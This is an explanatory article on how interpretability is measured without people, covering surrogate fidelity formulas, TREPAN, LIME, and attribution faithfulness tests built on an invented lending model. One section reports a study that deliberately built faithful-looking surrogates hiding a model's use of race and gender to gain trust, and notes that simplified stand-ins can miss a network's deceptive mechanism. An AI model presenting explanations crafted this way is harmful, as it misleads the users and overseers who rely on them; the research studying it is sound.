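# Fidelity and simplicity as automatic measures of interpretability, and how well they predict what people understand

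## Why interpretability is measured without people

Interpretability research, also called explainable AI, tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. It produces explanations, such as a short list of rules or a ranking of the inputs that mattered to a decision. Researchers could test an explanation by giving it to people and seeing what they can do with it, but most papers report a calculation instead, commonly of fidelity or simplicity. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness or correctness, is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Simplicity is how small or sparse the explanation is. Both are proxies that researchers compute instead of measuring what matters, which is whether people understand the model.

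### Black boxes and explanations

A black box is a model whose workings its user cannot see or follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that a company owns and keeps secret. This opacity matters in lending, for example, because two credit laws in the United States require creditors to give reasons for turning down a loan, as the review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) notes.

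Take an invented lender whose model has four yes/no inputs:

- A: the applicant has a steady income
- B: the applicant has low debt
- C: the applicant owns a home
- D: the applicant has a long credit history

The model approves an applicant if (A and B) or (C and D). Four yes/no facts make 16 possible applicants, and the model approves 7 of them. These are the five with at least three facts in their favour and two of the six with exactly two. The loan officers and the applicants do not see the rule, so the model is a black box to them. Someone who knows the rule can check any explanation against it, which is seldom possible with a real model.

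*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that a human can understand. By this definition, a presentation that nobody can follow is not an explanation.

Some models are small enough to read, so they need no separate explanation. If the lender published its rule, a loan officer could work out any decision by hand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, treats this as the strictest sense of transparency, in which a person can go through every step from the inputs and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton adds that no family of models is automatically transparent in this sense, because an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

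A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to imitate the outputs of a black box. "Approve anyone with a steady income and low debt" would be a surrogate for the lender's model. The lender's model approves everyone who meets this rule, but it also approves some people who don't, because they have a home and a long credit history. Rudin considers "explanation" a misleading word for surrogates, since they can reach the same decisions as the black box from quite different facts, and would rather call many of them summaries of predictions.

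An attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count attributions among the most common explanations in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, and mention LIME and SHAP as well-known methods for producing them. If an applicant got a loan because they had both a steady income and low debt, with nothing else in their favour, a sensible attribution would credit income and debt equally. The two scores would not show that neither alone would have been enough.

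A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that would have received a different prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. The invented lender could tell an applicant who has a steady income and a home, but neither low debt nor a long credit history, that either one would have changed the outcome. Wachter and colleagues see a case for offering several counterfactuals, because the smallest change is not always the most useful one. For example, an applicant may be able to pay off a debt much sooner than they could build a long credit history.

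### Three kinds of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced a widely used classification of ways to test an explanation.

In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanation in a real task. The lender's officers might review real files with explanations attached, while researchers count how many mistaken refusals the officers catch. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* gives the example of radiologists testing software that marks fractures in X-rays. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such experiments to measure, as a baseline, how much explanations written by other people help with the same task.

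Human-grounded evaluation still tests people, but with a task simple enough for laypeople. A researcher might show volunteers the lender's rule and a made-up applicant, and ask what the model would decide. This costs less and lets researchers recruit from a much larger pool. It suits general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand best when they are short of time.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. The researcher picks a formal definition of interpretability, and a program computes a score from it. A script could count the conditions in the lender's rule, or run a surrogate and the model on the same applicants and compare their decisions. For decision trees, the textbook chapter suggests depth as a possible proxy, with shorter trees scoring better.

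### How often people take part

Published counts of how many explainable AI papers test their methods with people vary widely. The lowest comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database and read the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases suggesting human involvement. In 128 of these, or 0.7% of the 18,254, people had tested the method. That percentage is almost certainly too low. The search included phrases like "human evaluation" and "user feedback", but its published list of terms omits "user study", a common name for such experiments. It would also have missed papers that mention participants only in the main text. Suh and colleagues argue that even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be only 7%.

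Surveys that looked inside the papers give higher figures. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve large conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found user studies in 22% of the papers, and domain experts took part in 23% of those studies, so about one paper in twenty tested its method on the people it was meant for. A third of the papers offered only hand-picked examples. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to have tested faithfulness. They used a language model to read the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' on 88% of 25 spot checks. Their survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. For machine-learning conferences,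 between a tenth and a fifth of papers with a user study is a fairer estimate than 0.7%. The surveys differ too much in venue and method to show whether the share has fallen.

Many interpretability metrics can be computed without people. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, collected 362 publications on this kind of evaluation and sorted their metrics into 41 groups.

### Why computed scores dominate, and what they assume

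Researchers measure interpretability without people largely for practical reasons. Experiments with people take time and money and often need an ethics board's approval, and Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that these requirements may be beyond a machine-learning researcher's means. Automatic measures are also faster, which matters because small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than any panel of volunteers could review. Another laboratory can repeat a fixed calculation on the same data, whereas Nauta and colleagues cite a complaint that user studies are "rarely replicable or even comparable". A developer can also build a computed score into training, so that the model becomes more interpretable by that measure as it learns.

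There is also an argument in principle for leaving people out, because they tend to favour explanations that are simple and close to what they already expected. This penalises a method that accurately reports something strange. Suppose an attribution shows that debt played no part in one of the lender's approvals. A loan officer may dismiss this as absurd, even though the model did approve the applicant because they had a home and a long credit history. Dembinsky and colleagues argue more generally that someone who meets an unexpected explanation cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

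That is a good reason to compute fidelity, which measures how closely an explanation matches a model and needs no reader, but a much weaker reason to compute simplicity. Researchers count rules because they expect shorter lists to be easier for people to read, and whether they are easier depends on the people reading them.

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought evaluation without people was most appropriate once experiments with humans had validated the kind of model or the measure in question, though they also accepted it for immature methods and for cases where a human experiment would be unethical. Using a score without that validation means assuming that better scores bring better understanding. Baer and colleagues split this assumption into two parts. The explanation has to reflect the model accurately, and that accuracy has to carry over into the reader's understanding. They write that a large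 literature deals with the first part, while the second remains largely untested. Accuracy doesn't guarantee understanding, since a complete printout of a neural network's weights has perfect fidelity but teaches a reader almost nothing. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose treating properties such as sparsity and stability as hypotheses, to be tested for each task before anyone relies on them.

### What a proxy might predict

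"Understanding" covers several abilities and attitudes, and experimenters measure them separately. A proxy may predict one and fail on another.

In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a new input. If the model gives $f(x)$ for an input $x$ and the person guesses $u(x)$, their score is the share of test inputs on which $u(x) = f(x)$. If the model refuses an applicant with a steady income and a home but high debt and a short credit history, the right answer is "refused", even if the participant is sure that the applicant would repay. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) calls forward simulation the most commonly used measure of how well people understand an AI system. With a surrogate in the person's place, the same formula measures fidelity, or how well the surrogate imitates the model. *Do Models Explain Themselves?*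 (2023) describes a person's ability to simulate a model as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor has to be human, and concludes that a faithful explanation may still not enable people to predict the model's output.

Many explanations reveal the model's output, so a participant asked to predict that output can simply read it in the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore explained one set of cases and tested people on another. They also measured how well participants did before seeing any explanations, and they balanced the cases between the model's correct and incorrect predictions so that nobody could score well just by knowing the true answer.

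Counterfactual prediction covers two different tasks. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, participants say what would have to change for the model to give another answer. Hase and Bansal made the change themselves and asked participants what the model would do next, which is easier to run with many people. For the refused applicant with an income and a home, participants would be asked either "What would get this person approved?" or "What would the model decide if their debt were low?" The two tasks may differ in difficulty. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people do forward simulation and also alter one attribute to flip a prediction. Participants were less accurate at flipping predictions, which the researchers attributed to having to reason backwards from the outcome.

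Response time is how long a person takes to reach an answer. Experimenters usually record it alongside accuracy, because two explanations can lead to equally good answers even when one requires far more effort to use.

Ratings record what people say about an explanation or about themselves. The survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) lists self-reported understanding, confidence and ease of understanding among the measures in use. Ratings are easy to collect but can be very crude. Suh and colleagues found papers that more or less asked participants, yes or no, whether they thought the method was explainable. High ratings are also weak evidence of anything beyond what people say. Hase and Bansal found that ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped people with counterfactual prediction.

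Reliance is what people do with the model's advice. Over-reliance means following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right. The ideal, called appropriate reliance, is to accept good advice and reject bad advice. Trust is different from reliance, since an officer may say they trust the lender's model and still often overrule it.

Error detection is the ability to notice that a model is doing something it should not. Suppose the lender's written policy forbids loans to anyone with high debt. The model breaks that policy whenever it approves a heavily indebted applicant who has a home and a long credit history. An officer who sees the full rule might notice this, but one who sees only the surrogate, "approve anyone with a steady income and low debt", will conclude that the model follows the policy.

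## Fidelity as agreement between a simple model and the black box

Surrogate fidelity measures how closely a simple model's decisions agree with those of the black box. The surrogate "approve anyone with a steady income and low debt" makes the same decision as the lender's model for most applicants, even though it would mislead the loan officer.

To compute fidelity, a researcher first chooses some inputs, which might be past loan applications or invented ones. They then run the black box on each input and record the output. Next they fit a simple model, such as a short rule or a small decision tree, to those outputs. Finally they compare the two models on held-out inputs, which played no part in the fitting, because a simple model can reproduce the cases it learned from and still go wrong on new ones. The lender's model has only 16 possible inputs, so the comparison can cover all of them.

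### Formulas for agreement

When the outputs are categories, such as "approve" and "refuse", the usual measure is the agreement rate:

$$\text{agreement}(g,f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[g(x_i)=f(x_i)]$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $g$ is the surrogate and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the held-out inputs. The term in the sum is 1 when the two outputs match and 0 when they don't. The lending surrogate approves the four applicants who have both a steady income and low debt, and the lender's model approves them too. The surrogate refuses the other 12, but the lender's model approves three of them because they have a home and a long credit history. The two therefore agree on 13 of 16 applicants, or 81%.

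That figure needs a baseline. A rule that refuses everyone agrees with the model on 9 of 16 applicants, or 56%, although it contains no information about how the model decides. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, proposes a score that builds the comparison in:

$$\text{skill}(g;r)=1-\frac{D(g,f)}{D(r,f)}$$

$D$ is the average squared difference between a predictor's output and the black box's, and $r$ is a reference predictor the researcher picks. A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than the reference. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the lending surrogate disagrees with the black box 3 times and the rule that refuses everyone disagrees 7 times, so the surrogate's skill is $1-3/7=0.57$.

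For numerical outputs, such as a predicted probability, researchers often report R-squared:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (f(x_i)-g(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (f(x_i)-\bar f)^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the black box's average output. This is the same skill score with the average as the reference. For the lending surrogate it comes to $1-3/3.94=0.24$, much lower than 0.57, because always guessing the average (7/16) produces smaller squared errors than always guessing 0.

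Sometimes only the order matters, for instance when a lender reviews the riskiest loans first. Kendall's tau compares how two models rank every possible pair of inputs. The version that allows for ties is

$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_g)(C+D+T_f)}}$$

In this formula, $C$ is the number of pairs that both models put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $T_g$ counts the pairs that tie only in the surrogate, and $T_f$ those that tie only in the black box. The 16 applicants form 120 pairs. The two models put 36 of them in the same order and none in opposite orders, while 27 tie only in the surrogate and 12 only in the lender's model. That gives $36/\sqrt{63\times 48}=0.65$.

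The same surrogate scores 0.81, 0.24 or 0.65 depending on the formula, so a fidelity of 0.8 means little unless the reader knows which formula was used.

### TREPAN

Researchers were already extracting rules from neural networks in the late 1980s, but many of their methods needed a particular kind of network or a special way of training it. The general method of imitating a black box with a simple model goes back to TREPAN, a program that Craven and Shavlik (1996) described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN needs only the network's outputs, so it could in principle imitate any black box.

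TREPAN builds a decision tree using the network to label inputs, and it can query the network as often as needed. Ordinary decision trees have fewer and fewer training examples left as they branch, so their lower branches are based on little data. To avoid this, when TREPAN runs short of examples at a branch, it generates new inputs that satisfy the conditions leading there and uses the network to classify them. It draws each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data. To choose which branch to extend next, it multiplies the share of inputs that reach each branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree, and picks the branch with the largest product. In the experiments, it stopped at 15 internal nodes.

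Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity as the percentage of test examples that the tree and the network classified alike. Across four datasets, it ranged from 85.7% for recognising DNA sequences to 95.9% for predicting politicians' party from their votes. They called comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and used the size of the tree in its place, without asking anyone to read the trees. The approach has stayed in use since. DFKI, a German AI research centre, keeps an online catalogue of evaluation metrics whose entry on surrogates cites papers from 1995 to 2024.

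TREPAN's trees can also use conditions of the form "at least $m$ of these $n$ facts hold". For the lender, the rule "approve anyone with at least three of the four facts in their favour" agrees with the model on 14 of 16 applicants, or 88%. Its fidelity is higher than that of "approve if A and B", but it treats the four facts as interchangeable, whereas the model pairs income with debt and home ownership with credit history. An applicant with only a steady income and low debt would conclude from this rule that they would be rejected, but the model approves them.

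### LIME's objective

TREPAN imitates a whole model. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a separate surrogate around each prediction that needs explaining. The idea is that a model too complicated to summarise everywhere may still behave simply near one input. For an input $x$, LIME looks for the surrogate

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

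$G$ is a family of simple models, such as linear ones. The first term measures infidelity near $x$, and the second, $\Omega(g)$, is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights. The infidelity term is a weighted squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Each $z$ is an altered copy of $x$, and $z'$ describes that copy in terms a person can read, such as which words of a text remain. $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the original and the copy (not the average disagreement above). The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as this distance grows, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of words in an explanation at $K$, which amounts to an infinite penalty for exceeding it.

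One applicant has a steady income and low debt but neither a home nor a long credit history. If LIME treats the first two facts like words in a text, it makes copies of the applicant by keeping or removing each one, which gives four cases: both facts, income only, low debt only, and neither. The lender's model approves only the first. For simplicity, this example weights all four cases equally. With $K=1$, a best-fitting linear surrogate is $0.5A$, where $A$ is 1 for a steady income and 0 otherwise, and its squared errors add up to 0.5. With $K=2$, the best fit is $-0.25+0.5A+0.5B$, where $B$ is 1 for low debt and 0 otherwise, and the errors fall to 0.25. The longer explanation is more faithful, but the applicant sees it only if the cap $K$ is at least 2. Neither surrogate includes home ownership or credit history, because removing facts from this applicant never produces a case that has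 them.

### Fidelity depends on the choice of inputs

The 81% for the lending surrogate assumes that all 16 kinds of applicant are equally common. The surrogate agrees with the model on only one of the four kinds with both a home and a long credit history, but on all of the other 12. If a share $p$ of the lender's customers have both a home and a long history, and income and debt are spread evenly among them, the agreement rate is $1-0.75p$. If 60% of customers were in this group, the same surrogate and model would have a fidelity of 55%.

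Average fidelity hides gaps like this in real data too. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared the fidelity of explanations across groups defined by sex or race, using data on income, bar exams, intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for some disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. For the lending surrogate, fidelity for the worst-served group is 56 percentage points below the average. Rebalancing the groups while fitting the surrogates narrowed some of the gaps in the study but did not close them, and the researchers recommend telling users about the gaps that remain.

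Local surrogates have a similar problem, because most of the sampled points may lie some way from the input being explained. Burger trained a neural network on artificial data, chose 50 points close to its decision boundary and fitted a surrogate around each. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109 close to the chosen point. Only 4.3% of the test samples fell in that inner zone, so they barely affected the overall score. The surrogate's skill relative to a constant prediction was 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.26 near the chosen point.

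Sampling can also produce impossible inputs. When Burger added random noise to five numerical features from census data, about 73% of the resulting records broke a physical constraint, mostly by having negative capital gains or losses. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. LIME's sampler, on a different set of features, produced such records only 0.2% of the time, so how serious the problem is depends on the data.

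Easy test cases also inflate fidelity. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) imitated an image classifier with small scorecards that add up points for parts such as wheels and rows of windows. The school-bus test set had about 4,000 random images and only 56 that the classifier labelled a school bus, so a card that rejected everything would have agreed with the classifier on more than 98% of them. To avoid this, *AtomEx* averaged the agreement rate on images the classifier accepted with the rate on images it rejected. On this measure, cards for twenty randomly chosen classes reached 98.4%. But most random images are easy to reject, and when the comparison images came from the five classes most similar to the target, fidelity was only 67% for beagles and 85% for school buses.

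A surrogate may also fail on kinds of input that its developers never tried. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* describes experiments from 2023 in which simplified versions of neural networks behaved much like the originals on familiar data but matched them less well on unfamiliar data, such as programming languages absent from training. The original often generalised better than its simplified version, so anyone studying the simplified version would have underestimated the original.

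### Fidelity is different from accuracy

Accuracy compares a model's output with the truth, while fidelity compares a surrogate's output with the black box's output. Suppose that everyone with a steady income and low debt repays their loan and nobody else does. The lending surrogate is then right about all 16 applicants and the lender's model about only 13, so the surrogate is the better rule for lending. Its fidelity is still 81%, because it disagrees with the model about three of the 16 applicants.

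Accuracy and fidelity differed in Craven and Shavlik's results. On the DNA task where fidelity was lowest, TREPAN's tree classified 87.6% of the test examples correctly but agreed with the network it was meant to describe on only 85.7%.

An explanation can also be faithful to a poor model. *Evolving Explanations* (Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler, 2026) used one language model to describe a formula in words and another to rebuild the formula from the description. The description passed if the two formulas never differed by more than a small tolerance on 200 sampled inputs. This is stricter than testing the average difference, because one large difference is enough to fail. On one dataset, the formulas fitted the data badly, with an R-squared between 0.12 and 0.30, but 90% of the descriptions passed. Mayrhuber and colleagues consider this desirable because users get an accurate account of what the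 model computes, even when the model is bad.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra query access to 32 models that predicted death or disability after a stroke. The surrogates it wrote matched the models' outputs with a mean R-squared of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a surrogate fitted by an analyst. GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight models without deliberately planted flaws. Only 11% of these held up in patients from a later period, compared with 6% of relationships picked at random. The models had learned a good deal of noise, which a faithful description reproduces. The closer match also took a longer description, with 128 terms in GPT-6 Astra's typical surrogate and 42 in the analyst's. Liu and Yang write that such a description can be tested but is not something a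 clinician "reads at a glance".

### What each simplification costs

Most studies report the fidelity of a finished surrogate. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, instead simplified a model one step at a time and measured what each step lost. They started from an equation that is open to inspection but too long to read comfortably. It predicts loan default from 42 features, multiplied together after raising each to its own power:

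$$z(x)=\alpha\prod_{j=1}^{42}x_j^{\beta_j}$$

When $\alpha$ is positive, the predicted risk rises with a feature if its exponent $\beta_j$ is positive and falls if the exponent is negative. An exponent of larger magnitude means a stronger effect. The full equation serves as the black box here, and each shorter version is a surrogate for it.

The first simplification was pruning, which drops the features with the smallest exponents. In the example that Lumadjeng and colleagues display, seven of the 42 remain, including total interest received, total payments and income. From the pruned equation they derived three kinds of rule:

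- The directional rule keeps only the sign of each exponent, so that every feature counts equally. It reads "predict default when total interest received is high, total payment is low", and so on through the seven features.
- The scorecard replaces each feature with a yes/no condition, such as whether total payments are below the median, and awards up to five points for it according to the size of the exponent. A loan with at least 11 of the 17 possible points counts as a likely default.
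- The tally gives every condition one point and flags a loan that meets at least six of the seven.

The scorecard and the tally can disagree. A loan that meets the two five-point conditions and a single one-point condition scores 11 on the scorecard but 3 on the tally, so only the scorecard flags it.

Lumadjeng and colleagues repeated this on three more financial datasets. They measured prediction by PR-AUC, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model ranks the rare bad cases nearer the top. A random ranking's PR-AUC is about equal to the share of bad cases in the data, shown below as "chance". They measured fidelity by Kendall's $\tau_b$ between each simplified score and the full equation's score. The figures are averages over five random splits of the data.

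| Dataset | Measure | Full equation | Pruned | Directional rule | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default (chance 0.101) | Prediction | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 | 0.300 |
| | Fidelity | 1.000 | 0.846 | 0.568 | 0.206 | 0.196 |
| Account fraud (chance 0.094) | Prediction | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 | 0.291 |
| | Fidelity | 1.000 | 0.845 | 0.831 | 0.670 | 0.656 |
| Credit default (chance 0.221) | Prediction | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.303 | 0.334 |
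| | Fidelity | 1.000 | 0.820 | 0.744 | 0.375 | 0.530 |
| Card fraud (chance 0.002) | Prediction | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| | Fidelity | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.614 | 0.259 | 0.406 |

Pruning had almost no effect on predictive performance, but it changed the ranking. Without ties, a $\tau_b$ of 0.85 means that the two models order about 92% of pairs the same way, and 0.70 means about 85%. On credit default, the directional rule predicted as well as the full equation but ranked people noticeably differently, so judging it by predictive performance alone would have overstated how closely it matched the full equation.

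Turning measurements into yes/no conditions lowered performance the most. On loan default, the scorecard's predictive score was little more than a third of the pruned equation's. On card fraud, both point systems performed close to chance, partly because the features are anonymised mixtures of other variables, for which "above the median" has no clear meaning. The tally discards more information than the scorecard but was more faithful on credit default and card fraud, so fidelity did not fall steadily as the rules got simpler.

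The fidelity of the directional rule can be estimated before anyone builds it. Let $\beta_j$ be the exponent of feature $j$, $d_j$ its sign (0 for dropped features) and $\Sigma_{jk}$ the covariance between the logarithms of features $j$ and $k$. For any two lists of weights $a$ and $b$, write $S(a,b)=\sum_{j,k}a_j\,\Sigma_{jk}\,b_k$. The logarithms of the two scores then have the correlation

$$\rho=\frac{S(\beta,d)}{\sqrt{S(\beta,\beta)\,S(d,d)}}$$

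and for suitably well-behaved data Kendall's tau is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$. The estimate is high when the retained exponents are similar in size and low when a few dominate, unless correlations between the features make up for the difference. On three of the datasets it missed the measured value by 0.017 on average. On account fraud it missed by 0.236, because the main features there are small whole numbers that produce many ties.

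Lumadjeng and colleagues also showed the four short versions for loan default and account fraud to 36 people. They analysed the answers of 14 people who worked in finance or risk and 20 AI researchers. Whichever version people saw, between 92% and 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. Participants rated all three rules as easier to understand than the pruned equation. When asked which version they would use in practice, the finance group chose the directional rule 57% of the time and a point system 29% of the time. The AI researchers chose a point system 72% of the time and the directional rule 18% of the time.

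The AI researchers thus mostly preferred the versions that had lost the most, though they could not have known this because nobody saw any performance figures. The comprehension question also tested only whether people could read the rule in front of them. Someone could read the loan scorecard perfectly and still have little idea how the 42-feature equation ranks borrowers, because the two rankings are only weakly related ($\tau_b=0.21$). The study is small and records preferences rather than decisions, so it is evidence about which formats seem easy to read, not which ones help people do their work. Other experiments have directly tested whether higher fidelity itself helps readers.

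### High fidelity from the wrong features

Rudin's objection that surrogates can reach the same decisions from different facts applies even when fidelity is very high. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, deliberately built such surrogates and tested them on law students. They asked 47 students which of 37 features a model should use when it advises judges on bail. The students most often objected to race and gender, and most often wanted it to use prior jail terms and prior failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender, ignored the two features the students wanted, and predicted correctly for 83% of held-out defendants.

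Next they fitted three surrogates to this model, controlling which features each could include. In the main experiment, 41 students each saw either the model itself or one of the surrogates, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
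| Surrogate with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the two wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

The three fidelity scores are within two percentage points of each other, but trust ranged from 10% to 88%. The students' written reasons confirmed that they judged the explanations largely by whether race and gender appeared, even though the instructions had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between the surrogates with and without race and gender is hard to explain by chance.

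Such surrogates are possible because features overlap. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that when a forbidden feature and an acceptable one always take the same value, a surrogate can use the acceptable one and reach perfect fidelity. Suppose that among the lender's applicants, everyone with a steady income owns a home and nobody else does. The rule "approve homeowners who have low debt or a long credit history" then matches the model on every applicant without using income. A fidelity test on the lender's existing customers would miss the difference, because it would show up only with an unusual applicant, such as a tenant with a steady income and low debt, whom the model approves and the rule refuses.

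One possible remedy is to let people ask for different views of the model, such as how it treats defendants of different races. Lakkaraju and Bastani tried this with six more students, and only one trusted the model. The result is encouraging, but six people are too few to show that the remedy works.

More recent work has found that surrogates can disagree about which features matter even when nobody designed them to. Burger (2026) fitted LIME's linear surrogates around 250 census records, changing only how the nearby samples were mixed. The top-ranked feature changed in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when the same sampling was repeated. The error on held-out records stayed almost the same, so fidelity was no basis for preferring one ranking over another. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises the same concern about simplified stand-ins for the insides of neural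 networks, since two networks can produce the same output by different internal algorithms. The original network may therefore have a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the stand-in.

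## Fidelity of feature importance scores

Researchers can compare a surrogate's predictions with the black box's, but an attribution consists only of scores, such as 0.5 for income and 0.3 for debt. Researchers usually test whether these scores match the model by changing the highest-scoring features and seeing how the output changes. There are several ways to do this, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same explanation.

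Under the lender's model, an applicant with all four facts in their favour qualifies for approval in two ways, through income and debt (A and B) and through home ownership and credit history (C and D). Losing any one fact would not change the decision.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Some tests apply to a set of features, called a rationale, rather than to individual scores. Researchers can get a rationale from an attribution by taking its few highest-scoring features.

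Sufficiency measures whether the features in the rationale are enough to produce the output. The researcher removes everything else from the input and runs the model again. Comprehensiveness measures whether the output depends on the rationale, so the researcher removes those features and keeps the rest. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define the two as

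$$\text{suff}(R)=f(x)-f(x_R),\qquad \text{comp}(R)=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R})$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's score for the decision it made, such as the probability of approval. $x_R$ is the input with only the rationale $R$ kept, and $x_{\setminus R}$ is the input with the rationale removed. If a rationale is faithful, the score should barely fall when only the rationale remains (low sufficiency) and should fall a lot when the rationale is removed (high comprehensiveness).

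For the lender, approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, and removing a fact means setting it to "no". The applicant with all four facts gives these results:

| Rationale | Sufficiency (0 is best) | Comprehensiveness (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 1 |
| All four facts | 0 | 1 |

"A and B" is perfectly sufficient, because a steady income and low debt are enough for approval. It also has the worst possible comprehensiveness, because without those two facts the applicant still qualifies through their home and credit history. "A and C" has the opposite results, because a steady income and a home are not enough for approval, but removing them leaves neither pair complete.

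Sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict here, though neither test contains a mistake. Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because a rationale does not come with a definite claim. An applicant who reads "steady income and low debt" could take it to mean that these facts were enough for approval, which is true, or that the approval depended on them, which is false. Sufficiency tests the first reading, and comprehensiveness tests the second.

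### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion use the whole ranking. In a deletion test, the researcher removes the top-ranked feature, then the top two, and so on, recording the model's output each time. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall early. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, so the output should rise early. If $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked features and $L$ is the number of steps, the average heights of the two curves are

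$$\text{Del}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}f(x_{\setminus S_k}),\qquad \text{Ins}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}f(x_{S_k})$$

Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. Some papers report the average drop, $f(x)-\text{Del}$, and call it AOPC. Others combine the two curves. For example, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve.

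Suppose one attribution for the applicant with all four facts ranks them A, B, C, D. Deleting them in that order gives the outputs 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and inserting them gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, so both averages are 0.6. A second attribution ranks them A, C, B, D. Deletion then gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and insertion gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, so both averages are 0.4. The second ranking is better by deletion, but the first is better by insertion.

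The combined score is zero for all 24 possible orders, including both rankings. This is reasonable because the four facts play equivalent parts in this decision, so no order of importance among them is correct. A researcher who reported only one of the curves would conclude that some orders were more faithful than others.

### Infidelity

Deletion and insertion ignore the size of the scores. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats them as predictions of how much the output will change. The researcher draws a random change $I$ to the input, multiplies it by the attribution $\phi$ to get a predicted drop, and compares that with the actual drop:

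$$\text{Infid}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The result is an average squared error, so lower is better. In the lender example, $I$ has a 1 for each fact the researcher removes and a 0 for each fact that stays.

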